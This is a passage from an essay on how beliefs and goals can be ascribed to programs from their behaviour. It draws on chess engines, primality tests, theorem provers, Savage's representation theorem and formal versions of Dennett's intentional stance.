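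According to its displayed score, such an engine believes White is lost. We can't tell from its moves whether it believes this or believes the position is a draw, because adding the same amount to the expected utility of every move doesn't change which move is best. A choice therefore shows how an engine ranks its options in a position, but not how good it believes they are.

Friedel contrasts this with a position in which White can draw only by sacrificing a bishop and then advancing its pawns one after another to seal off the board. Engines chose a different first move and lost. Here the misjudgement is visible in the choice of move, because every move except the sacrifice loses.

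There is some evidence that these engines hold a specific false belief, that enough extra material always wins. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?* reports that the engine Fritz 13 recognised the draw in Penrose's position with two of the black bishops removed. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes similar tests in which Stockfish recognised the draw in one variation of the position but not with another black pawn added, which suggested that engines misjudge the position when the amount of material passes some threshold.

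However, an extra pawn may also put the draw further beyond what the engine can search. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw when both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so each pawn move restarts the count. ChessBase expected engines to go on shuffling their bishops and displaying a high score until their search reached this limit. An engine that could search to the end of every game would not need a rule of thumb about material. Real engines have to rely on one where their search stops, so a mistake about a fortress usually involves both a bad rule of thumb and a search too short to correct it.

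The rule of thumb may also be a good one overall. A commenter on Friedel's article argued that real fortresses are probably much rarer than positions that only look like fortresses. If so, an engine that treats both as wins is making the less damaging mistake. We might then say the engine is making a sensible bet about such positions, although a 99% estimate of its chance of winning would still be too high.

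An interpreter can find some errors without knowing the right answer. If we turn the board round and swap the colours, the player to move has exactly the same chances as before, so if an engine evaluates those chances differently, at least one of its evaluations must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used mirrored positions, among other tests, to look for contradictions in engines' evaluations, and found failures in Leela. For positions with only a few pieces, the interpreter can also look up the correct result in an endgame tablebase.

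Newer engines may handle fortresses better. When it announced Stockfish 18, released on 31 January 2026 (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds*, 2026), the Stockfish team wrote that changes to the search allow the engine to evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but gave no figures. In its announcement of the next version, Stockfish 19, the team claimed a further gain of up to 44 rating points and did not mention fortresses.

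### What successful predictions leave open

Dennett defends the intentional stance because it predicts moves that nobody could work out from a chess computer's circuitry. He says that in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so the stance rules out most of the alternatives even when it can't identify a single move. He wrote in 1971 that people are free not to treat the computer as rational, but would then have to "accept its checkmates".

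The agreement rates give a rough idea of how well this works. If we had used Stockfish to predict what an engine that wants to win would do, we would have predicted Leela's exact move 47% of the time. Monroe and Chalmers put the average number of legal moves at about 20, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. Dennett acknowledged that his predictions would fail whenever the computer was better than he was at finding the best move, and today's engines are better at this than any person. Anyone who could always predict Stockfish's move by working out the best one would play as well as Stockfish. But people can still predict that it will recapture a queen and that it will beat them.

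We can't identify an engine's goal just by checking which goal best predicts its moves. Maia 1900 would have predicted Leela's move 63% of the time, so "Leela wants to play like a person rated 1900" predicts its moves better than "Leela wants to win" does when we use Stockfish to choose the winning moves. We still have good reason to reject the first description, because Leela wins games that no person rated 1900 could win and avoids mistakes that such people make. But these reasons only count against imitation of a fairly weak player, and imitation becomes harder to distinguish from trying to win as the imitated player gets stronger.

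Engineers also build chess networks that imitate strong engines. Monroe and Chalmers discuss one by Ruoss and colleagues, which learned to reproduce the judgements of a search-based engine and reached grandmaster strength without searching. Stockfish's evaluation network now learns from positions that a Leela network has scored. When such a network rates a position as winning for White, it might believe that White is winning, or that its teacher would rate the position as winning. If the position is a fortress and the teacher also wrongly rates it as winning, the first belief is false and the second is true, but the network would play the same move whichever belief it held.

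## Reading beliefs from how a program's output depends on mathematical facts

An interpreter who doesn't know a program's purpose can still ask which facts its output depends on. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, so it carries information about the temperature whatever the thermometer is used for. Christiano's remaining procedure applies this idea to programs. His example in *Towards formalizing universality* is a program C that returns 1 when given the number 113327. If C would have returned 0 had 113327 been composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers), we can conclude that C "knows" that 113327 is prime.

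The number 113327 is prime. Every composite number has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, and no integer from 2 to 336 divides 113327.

### Supposing that a prime number were composite

Christiano's example relies on a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. We can test an ordinary counterfactual, such as "If the room had been colder, the reading would have been lower", by cooling the room, but we can't make 113327 composite.

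Ordinary logic doesn't help with such claims, because everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that 7 divided 113327. It also divides 113323, so it would have to divide the difference, 4. It doesn't, so we have a contradiction, from which we can prove both that C would have returned 0 and that it would have returned 1.

Some logical counterfactuals still seem to make sense. Suppose C works by trial division, dividing its input by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and returning 0 if any division leaves no remainder. If 113327 had been composite, one of those divisions would have left no remainder, and C would have returned 0. Here we imagine that one division comes out differently and the rest of arithmetic is unchanged.

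This doesn't work so well for a program based on Wilson's theorem, which states that a whole number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when n divides (n − 1)! + 1, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. The program returns 1 if n passes this test, so it gives the same answers as trial division for every n above 1. But if we suppose only that one small division came out differently, 113327 still divides the number the program calculates, so the program still returns 1 and apparently doesn't know that 113327 is prime. If we instead insist that Wilson's theorem stays true, the output changes and the program does know. We can therefore ascribe different beliefs to two programs with the same input-output behaviour, depending on which parts of mathematics we hold fixed, and there is no agreed rule for choosing those parts. Christiano wrote that his procedure is not a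 precise definition, and that he wasn't sure it could be made into one.

One option is to treat the supposition as a matter of ignorance. A commenter on *Knowledge is Freedom*, a blog post that Christiano cites for a related idea, suggested that something "could" be the case if a process of proof has not ruled it out. Someone who hasn't checked whether 113327 is prime can sensibly wonder what C would return if it were composite. They can't once they have proved that it is prime, so on this view the beliefs we ascribe to C depend on what we have had time to prove ourselves.

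We can also ask what C returns for composite numbers of about the same size as 113327, instead of what it would return if 113327 itself were composite. We can answer this from the record of inputs and outputs without supposing anything impossible, but the interpreter has to decide which numbers are similar enough to count.

### A primality test that fails at 341

Fermat's little theorem implies that if n is an odd prime, 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The base-2 Fermat test uses this fact to look for primes. It returns 1 if the remainder is 1 and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for 7, because 2^6 = 64 = 9 × 7 + 1, and 0 for 9, because 2^8 = 256 = 28 × 9 + 4. The test is fast because it can build up the power by repeated squaring and keep only the remainder at each step. For 113327 this takes 16 squarings and a few doublings, whereas trial division by 2 and the odd numbers takes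 168 divisions.

The test correctly separates primes from composites among the odd numbers from 3 to 339. It fails at the next odd number, 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2^10 = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, dividing 2^10 by 341 leaves a remainder of 1. The test uses 2^340, which equals (2^10)^34 and so also leaves a remainder of 1. The test therefore returns 1, although 341 is composite. The only other odd numbers below 1,000 that it gets wrong are 561 and 645.

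We could say that the program is wrong about whether 341 is prime, or that it is right about a different property, namely whether 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. An interpreter who had seen its outputs only for odd numbers up to 339 could not have told these properties apart. The output for 341 separates them, but we still can't tell from it which one the program has beliefs about.

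Surprisingly, Christiano's procedure ascribes to the test no belief, true or false, about whether 341 is prime. The test returned 1 for 341, and by Fermat's theorem it would also have returned 1 if 341 had been prime, so its output doesn't depend on whether 341 is prime. To ascribe a false belief, we would first have to decide that an output of 1 means "prime", which is the kind of code that question-and-answer methods need.

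The output depends on the remainder for every number, including 341. This is not enough to establish the second description, because a program's output always depends most closely on whatever the program calculates. If this dependence determined what a program's beliefs were about, no program could have a belief about anything beyond its own calculations, and no image classifier could have a belief about dogs instead of fur and ears. We might instead consider how the program is used. If someone uses the test to choose primes for encryption, it is natural to call the output for 341 a mistake. If a mathematician uses the same program to collect composite numbers that behave like primes, the output is correct.

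Christiano also suggests a probabilistic version. If C would *probably* have returned 0 had the number been composite, we can say that C knows the number is "probably prime". We can put a figure on this if we are willing to average over many numbers. Below one million, the Fermat test returns 1 for 78,497 odd primes and 245 composite numbers. If someone picks a number in this range at random and the test returns 1, the probability that it is prime is

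78,497 / (78,497 + 245) ≈ 0.997.

This version can ascribe mistakes, since it ascribes to the test a credence of 0.997 in the false claim that 341 is prime. But the figure depends on how people choose the numbers they test. It is 1 if they choose only odd numbers from 3 to 339, and 0 if they choose only composite numbers that pass the test.

### Knowledge as a choice of policies

*Knowledge is Freedom* defines knowledge by what it allows an agent to do. The agent might be in any one of a set of environments. A policy p specifies an action p(e) for each environment e, and P is the set of policies that the agent could follow. A fact φ groups the environments by the value φ(e), which might be "blue sky" or "no blue sky".

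An agent branches on a fact by following one policy if the fact has one value and another policy if it has a different value. For each value v, we pick a policy p_v from P. The combined policy is

c(e) = p_v(e), where v = φ(e).

The agent knows the fact if every policy we can build in this way is already in P. For example, suppose someone can press either a red button or a green one, whatever the weather. If they know whether the sky is blue, they can also press red when it is blue and green when it isn't. Someone in a windowless room can still press either button, but can't make the choice depend on whether the sky is blue.

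The definition gives a sensible account of a person who uses the Fermat test. They can press red when it returns 1 and green when it returns 0, so they know its result. They can't branch on whether the number is prime, because they would press the wrong button for 341. *Knowledge is Freedom* calls this partial knowledge, where an agent knows a fact that nearly always matches the one it is interested in. The post also covers knowledge that is reliable in some cases and leaves the agent uncertain in others. This also describes the Fermat test, since an odd number that returns 0 is always composite, but one that returns 1 could be either prime or composite.

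This definition also has odder consequences. By this definition, an agent with time to work out either of two facts, but not both, knows neither, because it can't follow a policy that checks the first fact and then, in some cases, the second. An agent that can only work out the first fact does know it, even though it has fewer options. An agent also can't know its own action. If it could branch on what it does, it could follow the contradictory policy "press green if I press red, and otherwise press red".

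The more serious problem for programs is that, under this definition, an agent with only one available action knows everything. Any combination of its policies is the one policy it already has, so it satisfies the definition for every fact. The same is true of any fixed program, even one with many possible outputs, because it has only one policy. The Fermat test would therefore know whether its input is prime, along with every unrelated fact.

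A commenter on the post proposed a repair: for any two values of the fact, one of the agent's policies must act differently in some environment with the first value than in some environment with the second. The commenter described this as a condition for being able to demonstrate knowledge, and the agent with only one action fails it. But the Fermat test passes, because it returns 1 if someone gives it a 3 under a blue sky and 0 if someone gives it a 4 under a grey one. It therefore still counts as knowing the colour of the sky. To exclude this, we would have to specify which other policies the program could have followed, and the post's author admits to being confused about what "could" means here.

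Neither version works for a fixed mathematical fact. The weather and the number someone types in differ between environments, but 113327 is prime in all of them. Branching on a fact that never varies always leads to the same policy, so by the original definition every agent knows that 113327 is prime. Under the repaired definition, an agent could demonstrate this knowledge only by acting differently in an environment where 113327 is composite. No such environment exists, so no agent can demonstrate it. A definition under which some agents know that 113327 is prime and others don't would need environments where it is composite, and so would again depend on the logical counterfactual.

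### Knowledge that never affects an action

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) examined whether we can recognise knowledge by its effect on what an agent does. His best attempt at a definition relies on a physical intervention. A computer-driven go-kart detects a right-hand bend and plans for it. If someone replaced the bend with a left-hand one at the last moment, the kart would take it worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally. A simpler kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall, would do equally well either way. The definition measures how much a kart had learned about the course by how much worse it performs after the swap.

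We can try the same thing on trial division. Suppose the program has divided 113327 by every number from 2 to 200 without finding a divisor, and someone replaces the input with 113325. The program carries on from 201, finds no divisor, and wrongly returns 1. If it had started with 113325, it would have found the divisor 3 almost at once. The error shows the program had already worked out that nothing from 2 to 200 divides its number. However, the swap changes the input rather than the mathematics, and someone has to interfere with the program while it is running, which we can't do with only a record of inputs and outputs.

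Flint rejected his own definition because of a counterexample in which a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, yet a visitor who came aboard earlier would have seen knowledge accumulating. Similarly, a program might find the divisors of its input, store them in memory, erase them, and return 0 every time. Christiano's procedure would ascribe no beliefs to this program, because its output doesn't depend on anything.

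We could count what the crew might have done with the map instead of what they did. John Wentworth proposed such a model in a comment on Flint's post. In his model, an agent chooses an action for every possible world, and a lack of information constrains those choices. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same way, and a label on the iron removes the constraint. On this view the map counts as knowledge because it gave the crew new options, even though they never took them. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought we count the map as knowledge because we expect somebody could read it. If so, whether a program's memory contains knowledge depends partly on who or what is around to read it.

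### Three sets of beliefs for one theorem prover

A theorem prover seems like an easier case, because its beliefs are already sentences. It starts from axioms, which are sentences assumed without proof, and applies rules to derive new sentences from old ones. A checker, usually a much simpler program, then accepts a finished proof only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* called deduction probably the simplest case for ascribing beliefs, in which we say that the system believes X if it deduces X.

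But we could also ascribe to the prover everything that its checker would accept, or everything that follows from its axioms. Suppose a prover is working on 113327 and can take only two kinds of step. It can add a line stating that some number does not divide 113327. Once it has such lines for 2 and for every odd number from 3 to 335, it can add a final line stating that 113327 is prime. The full proof has 169 lines, but the checker rejects any proof longer than 100 lines. The prover has so far tried only 2, 3, 5 and 7.

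| | Derived so far | Checker would accept a proof | Follows from the axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 does not divide 113327 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 331 does not divide 113327 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 113327 is prime | No | No | Yes |

If we ascribe only what the prover has derived, its beliefs change with every step. This also treats a sentence it could prove in one more line the same as one that would take it a century to prove. If we go by what the checker accepts, the prover's beliefs depend on a limit that an engineer may have set to save memory. A faulty checker might also accept an invalid proof of a false sentence that doesn't follow from the axioms. The remaining choice, ascribing everything that follows from the axioms, avoids these problems but creates a larger one.

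### Logical omniscience

The computer scientist Kurt Konolige opened *Belief and Incompleteness* with an imaginary conversation between two chess programs. One asks whether the other knows the rules of chess, and the other says it does. "Then you know whether White has a forced initial win or not", the first continues. The other replies that, on reflection, it must, and they agree that there is no reason to play.

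The programs' reasoning is almost right. The rules don't let a game go on for ever, so there are finitely many possible games, and the rules determine whether White can always win. However, no foreseeable computer could search through all those games. The reasoning assumes logical omniscience, which means that anyone who believes something also believes everything that follows from it. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out the absurd consequence that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, knows all its theorems.

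The assumption is built into a common way of modelling belief, in which someone believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world that fits what they believe. If a sentence follows from their beliefs, it is true in all of those worlds, so they believe it too. Since 113327 is prime in every possible world, everyone believes that it is prime under this model. Logical counterfactuals are also hard to define because there is no possible world in which the mathematics is different.

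Konolige wanted a model that allows for several kinds of failure. In a paper that Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985) reprinted in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, he describes the chess case as a lack of resources, since each step is easy but there are far too many. A school pupil who can't solve x + a = b may have plenty of time but not know that one can subtract the same amount from both sides. Someone may also have the time and the rules but wrongly set aside a relevant fact. In Konolige's example, three advisers each have to work out the colour of the spot on their own forehead, and one fails because he decides that another adviser's beliefs are irrelevant.

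His solution was the deduction model, which Konolige (1984) developed at length in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*. It represents a believer by a set of base sentences B and a set of rules R for deriving new sentences. The believer's beliefs are

bel(B, R) = {p : p can be derived from B using R}.

The rules in R must never lead from true sentences to false ones, but they needn't be strong enough to derive everything that follows. The pupil's B contains the equation, but R lacks the rule about subtraction, so the pupil doesn't believe the solution. For the chess programs, Konolige used rules that apply only down to a certain depth in the tree of possible moves. Such a program can know the rules of chess and still have no belief about whether White has a forced win. If R is strong enough to derive every consequence, the beliefs are the same as in the possible-worlds model.

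Konolige's model suits a depth limit because the limit cuts off each line of play at a fixed point, regardless of what happens in the others. If a chess engine instead has one minute to examine a whole position, whether it reaches a conclusion in one line depends on how long it spent on the others. Konolige acknowledged that his model only approximates such cases.

The deduction model also ascribes every belief that the rules can derive, even those the believer has not derived. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* criticises the model for ignoring the effort that deduction takes. If our prover had no limit on proof length, the model would ascribe to it the belief that 113327 is prime before it had tried a single division.

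Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, count as beliefs only what a believer can see without conscious effort. They start from how people ordinarily use the word "believe". Most people who can say whether twelve is a prime number would claim to have known the answer for a long time, even if they had never thought about it, whereas most who can say whether 97 is prime have to work it out first, and would say that they know it now.

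In their model, each believer has a "belief machine" with two functions. ASK(S, p) returns yes or no, and the machine's beliefs in state S are the sentences p for which it returns yes. TELL(S, p) returns the machine's new state after someone tells it p. The machine may reason before it answers, but it must always finish. A theorem prover would be a belief machine if we gave it one second per question and counted "no proof found" as a no. It might well believe that 12 is not prime but have no belief about whether some much larger number is prime.

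Because ASK must always finish, belief machines can't represent some believers that Konolige's model allows. If a set of rules is strong enough to derive every logical consequence, no program can always determine whether a given sentence is among them, so no belief machine could match it. A belief machine can also drop beliefs when TELL gives it new information. Someone who learns that the shop is closed usually stops believing that it is open. In Konolige's model, new information can only be added to the base sentences, so the person would believe both.

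For machines that accept everything people tell them and meet some further conditions, the two models are closer than this suggests. Kaplan and Schubert prove that there is such a machine that no finite set of Konolige's rules can reproduce. But an infinite set can reproduce any such machine, because it can contain a separate rule for every conclusion the machine draws from every possible set of information. The rules then describe the machine's beliefs perfectly without explaining how it arrives at them.

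Kaplan and Schubert also show when it is safe to work out another believer's beliefs by simulation. Suppose Ann knows some of Bob's beliefs and has the same kind of belief machine. She can tell those beliefs to a fresh copy of the machine, ask it about p, and conclude that Bob believes p if it answers yes. They prove that this works if the machine meets three conditions. Telling it something it already believes must not change its beliefs. It must be possible to reproduce any set of its beliefs by telling a fresh machine a finite list of sentences, each of which it accepts without dropping any others. The order of such a list must not matter.

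This ascription procedure is supported by a proof, but it relies on information that a list of outputs doesn't include. Ann needs to know how Bob's machine works and some of what he already believes. For an arbitrary program, we would also have to choose how long it may take to answer, and a different time limit may lead us to ascribe different beliefs.

### Searching for proofs at random

In the comments on his post, Christiano suggested considering a theorem prover that searches for proofs at random. Suppose it takes a sentence, generates random strings of symbols, and passes each to a checker. If the checker accepts a string as a proof of the sentence, the program returns "proved". If time runs out first, it returns "no proof found".

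Such a program would be extremely slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, so if only one of them proved the sentence, the program would need about that many attempts on average. With unlimited time, it would almost certainly find a proof of any sentence that has one, as long as every string has some chance of coming up. Its answers would then match those of a prover that tries every string in order. With a realistic time limit, the sentences it proves depend on luck. Two copies with the same axioms and checker could prove different sentences, and they would then have different beliefs if we ascribe to each copy what it has proved.

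Christiano's procedure gives a clearer result. If the program returns "proved" and the checker works properly, the answer depends on the existence of a proof, because the checker would have rejected every string without one. We can therefore say that the program knows the sentence is provable. If the program returns "no proof found", we can't ascribe any belief about the sentence to it, because it would almost certainly have returned this whether or not a proof existed. The Fermat test, by contrast, is more reliable when its answer is negative. For odd numbers, it is certain to be right when it returns 0 but only very likely to be right when it returns 1.

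The random prover's successes are reliable because of the checker, not the search. Christiano makes a similar point about an automated mathematician that looks for proofs and submits them to a checker. He would trust its results even without a long record of success, because he understands why the method works. With an image classifier he didn't understand, he would have to rely on how well it had done on earlier photographs.

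How a prover searches can suggest further beliefs. If a prover always tries induction first when a sentence is about all whole numbers, we might infer that it believes induction is likely to work there, just as we inferred from a chess engine's moves that it values a pawn at two to four tempi. The random prover is equally likely to try any string of a given length, so its search doesn't suggest that it believes one method of proof is more promising than another.

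## Why the same behaviour fits many sets of beliefs

Suppose that a woman takes an umbrella to work. Perhaps her credence in rain is 0.3, and the umbrella would gain her 10 units of utility if it rains and cost her 4 if she carries it around on a dry day. Her expected gain from taking it is

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 3 − 2.8 = 0.2.

Or perhaps her credence in rain is 0.6, but she doesn't much mind getting wet and hates carrying an umbrella in the sun, so she would gain only 5 or lose 7. Her expected gain is then

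0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 7 = 3 − 2.8 = 0.2.

She takes the umbrella either way, although in one explanation she expects a dry day and in the other a wet one.

Offering her a bet may not tell us which explanation is right. Suppose a colleague offers her £1 if it rains, in return for 40p if it doesn't. On the first explanation, if a pound is worth one unit of utility to her in any weather, the bet has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.02, so she accepts. On the second explanation, she cares half as much about the umbrella in the rain (5 instead of 10) and 1.75 times as much about it in dry weather (7 instead of 4). If the value she places on money changes by the same factors, the bet's expected utility is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.4, which is again 0.02. On both explanations, she will accept the bet at 40p and refuse it at 45p.

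The trick works for every choice she could make. Let P(s) be her credence in a state of the world s, such as rain, and let U(a, s) be the utility to her of doing a in that state. The expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s).

Now take any other credences Q that treat the same states as possible, and define new utilities

V(a, s) = U(a, s) × P(s) / Q(s).

Multiplying Q(s) by V(a, s) gives P(s) × U(a, s), so every option has the same expected utility as before. Her choices depend only on these products of probability and utility. Taking the umbrella fits any credence q in rain between 0 and 1, if she would gain 3/q by taking it in the rain and lose 2.8/(1 − q) by taking it on a dry day. With a credence of 0.01, she would gain 300 or lose about 2.83. With 0.99, she would gain about 3.03 or lose 280. If she cares about what happens in both kinds of weather, her choices rule out only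 credences of 0 and 1, since no utility can make up for a probability of zero.

Fining her for inaccurate reports of her credence doesn't help either. Suppose we ask for a number r and fine her (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't. On the first explanation, her expected loss is 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r², which is smallest when r is 0.3. On the second, it is 0.6 × 0.5(1 − r)² + 0.4 × 1.75r², which is equal. So she says 0.3 even if her credence is 0.6, because a fine hurts her more on a dry day.

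Nor does new evidence separate the explanations, as long as they agree about what the evidence means. Suppose she hears a forecast of rain, and both explanations say she believes that forecasters predict rain on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. These figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence in each state. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply each credence by its likelihood and then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. Her credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 0.63 on the first explanation and from 0.6 to 0.86 on the second. Her expected gain from the umbrella becomes

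(0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 4) / 0.38 = 1.84 / 0.38

on the first and

(0.6 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 7) / 0.56 = 1.84 / 0.56

on the second. The numerators match because each likelihood multiplies the same product as before. The denominators differ, but each divides all her options equally, so they don't affect which option is best. After a forecast of dry weather, both numerators are −1.64 and she leaves the umbrella at home. If the explanations disagreed about how reliable forecasts are, her reactions could tell them apart, but only if we don't let her utilities depend on the forecast as well.

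### How Savage gets a unique probability

This seems to contradict a result that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954. He considered a person who ranks acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If the ranking obeys certain axioms, it matches a ranking by expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. The utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem.

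Savage gets a single set of probabilities because he assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. For the woman, a pound must be worth as much in the rain as in the sun. This rules out the second explanation of her behaviour and leaves a credence of 0.3. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, worked out what remains without the assumption. Letting utilities depend on the state means dropping one of Savage's axioms, P4. Under P4, someone who would rather win a prize on one event than on another has the same preference for any other prize. This allows us to rank events by likelihood from a person's bets.

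However, someone can obey all of Savage's axioms and still have utilities that depend on the state. The two explanations of the umbrella predict exactly the same preferences, so no axiom about preferences can distinguish them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed out that Savage's probability is unique only given a choice of which outcomes count as constant, and that a different choice can give a different probability.

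For example, suppose the colleague also offers tokens for a taxi ride. A ride costs £7 when it rains and £2 when it doesn't, and the woman can always sell a token for the price of a ride. If we assume that a pound is worth the same to her in any weather, her credence in rain is 0.3. A token that she gets only if it rains is then worth 0.3 × £7 = £2.10 to her, and one that she gets only if it stays dry is worth 0.7 × £2 = £1.40. If we instead assume that a ride is worth the same to her in any weather, we will conclude that her credence in rain is 0.6, because she values the first token one and a half times as much as the second. Each assumption gives a single answer, but we can't tell from her choices which assumption to make. If her credence is in fact 0.6 and she cares less about money when it rains, an interpreter who measures value in pounds will wrongly conclude that it is 0.3.

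The philosopher Lyle Zynda also denied that such theorems reveal a person's real credences. As McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, he discussed how the same preferences can have several representations even when the form of the representation is fixed. We can also change the form. Suppose we measure belief on a scale from 1 to 10, so that a credence of p becomes 9p + 1, and say that the woman subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before she weighs her options. She makes the same choices as before, but the numbers we call her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Her behaviour doesn't rule out this description, though it may seem pointlessly complicated.

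Economists have tried to restore a unique answer. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences that depend on events, which allow many possible probabilities. They then offered an economic reason for selecting one. Such a reason may be good, but it comes from the theorist and not from the person's choices.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives a stronger reply. In its model, people choose strategies, which specify an action and a bet for each possible observation. The bets pay out according to which effects follow. Given the model's axioms, we can identify from people's choices which bets have the same utility whatever happens, instead of having to assume it. The result is a unique set of probabilities for each action.

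We can rule out more sets of beliefs when people can influence what happens. Suppose a roof has a 0.3 chance of leaking, or 0.1 if its owner repairs it. We try the same trick as before, doubling the credence in a leak and halving the utility of everything that happens if there is one. Without the repair, the credences become 0.6 and 0.4, which means multiplying the credence in no leak by 4/7. With the repair, the same factors give 0.2 and about 0.51, which add up to only 0.71. To make them add up to 1, we would have to scale up the figures for repairing the roof but not those for leaving it alone, and this could change which option is better. The trick therefore fails, unless we also let the utilities of leaks and dry rooms depend on whether the owner made the repair.

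### An interpretation for every program

Savage starts with a person's preferences, including preferences among acts that nobody will ever offer them. For a program, we may have only its inputs and outputs. McGregor and colleagues developed a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance that starts from these inputs and outputs.

They represent a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action after every history of inputs and actions. The policy may involve randomness, and it does not describe what happens inside the system. Time moves in steps, and the sets of inputs and actions are finite. They assume that the interpreter knows the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise.

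A teleo-environment is an imagined environment with a goal built in. At each step it takes in the system's action and returns an input for the system, along with a signal the system doesn't see, which is either "success" or "nothing". A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, McGregor and colleagues say we may ascribe to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of achieving success there. The teleo-environment doesn't have to resemble the environment the system is really in.

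For example, suppose a program presses the left button after a red light and the right button after a green one. We could say it wants food, and believes that the matching button has a one in two chance of releasing some, that the other button releases nothing, and that the machine might break down for good after any press. Given these beliefs, its policy is optimal, because every wrong press wastes a chance to get food. But the policy would also be optimal if the program believed that the matching button had a one in ten chance of releasing food, or that 99% of the lights were red. So even if we know that the program wants food and is perfectly rational, we can't tell from its behaviour how likely it believes the matching button is to release food, or how often it expects a red light.

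The first general result is that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. We can therefore say that a stone, a sorting program or a coin-tosser believes it is in this environment and is acting optimally.

That interpretation fits everything, so it can't predict what any particular system will do. We might therefore ask for a teleo-environment with only one optimal policy, so that we can work out the behaviour from the environment. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses actions at random.

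A random policy can't be the only best one. Suppose a system tosses a coin to choose between left and right and then carries on in some fixed way. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities it would have if it always started with left and if it always started with right. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of these two policies does at least as well as tossing the coin.

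For the other half of the theorem, McGregor and colleagues take an arbitrary deterministic policy and build an environment to suit it. The environment sends random inputs and, as long as the system follows the policy, gives a success signal with probability 3/4 at each step. After the first departure from the policy, the environment turns into the doom environment. A system that never departs eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that departs at its first action has had only one chance of success, so it fails with probability 1/4. One that departs at its tenth action has had ten chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. Any departure, however late, therefore lowers the probability of success, so the original policy is the only optimal one.

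In this construction, success can't be certain at the first step, because then nothing the system did afterwards would make any difference, and many policies would tie. The inputs have to be random for a similar reason. If some input could never arrive, the system's response to it wouldn't matter.

The theorem lets us work out the behaviour from the right teleo-environment, but not the teleo-environment from the behaviour. In the button example, every payout probability between 0 and 1 gives a different environment with the same unique best policy. The specially built environment also has this best policy, and it gives a trivial interpretation in which the program believes that it must press exactly the buttons it does press or have no chance of success. For quicksort, this interpretation ascribes the belief that [5, 6] is the only acceptable reply to [6, 5], but no belief about which number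 is larger.

McGregor and colleagues contrast their framework with Savage's theorem, where the possible representations are related by fairly simple transformations. In their framework, the interpretations of a single policy can be of very different kinds. They consider this a strength because it reflects the idea that people can take the intentional stance in more than one way. But they acknowledge that the framework doesn't determine which interpretation is better or more natural, and they doubt that the trivial interpretation will often be fruitful.

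Two different accounts of a system's beliefs may even count as the same teleo-environment. Suppose we say the program believes that when the light is red, the food is behind the left door, and that the left button opens the left door. We could instead say it believes that the food is behind the right door and that the left button opens the right door. The framework doesn't distinguish between these accounts, because the program never sees the doors and each press has the same result in both accounts. McGregor and colleagues describe a similar limitation, a form of logical omniscience. Someone may be sure that a jar holds seven biscuits without having worked out that this number squared is 49. The framework can't represent such a person, because both claims describe the same state of the jar.

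### Updating and limited memory

McCarthy wanted ascribed beliefs to change in a reasonable way, but for policies of unlimited complexity, this condition doesn't eliminate any interpretations. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any possible exchange of actions and inputs, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule and takes account of what the system did and what input it received, but it also assumes that the system has not succeeded yet, whether or not it has.

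In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent needs to succeed at least once. It believes with probability 0.9 that its first step succeeded and took it to place X, where only action A can bring another success. Otherwise the step failed and took it to place Y, where only action B can succeed. The agent can't tell the two places apart. It should do B, because in X it has already achieved its goal and its choice matters only in Y. On this interpretation, the agent does B while thinking X is nine times as likely as Y, though an observer might take the same action as a sign that it believed it was in Y.

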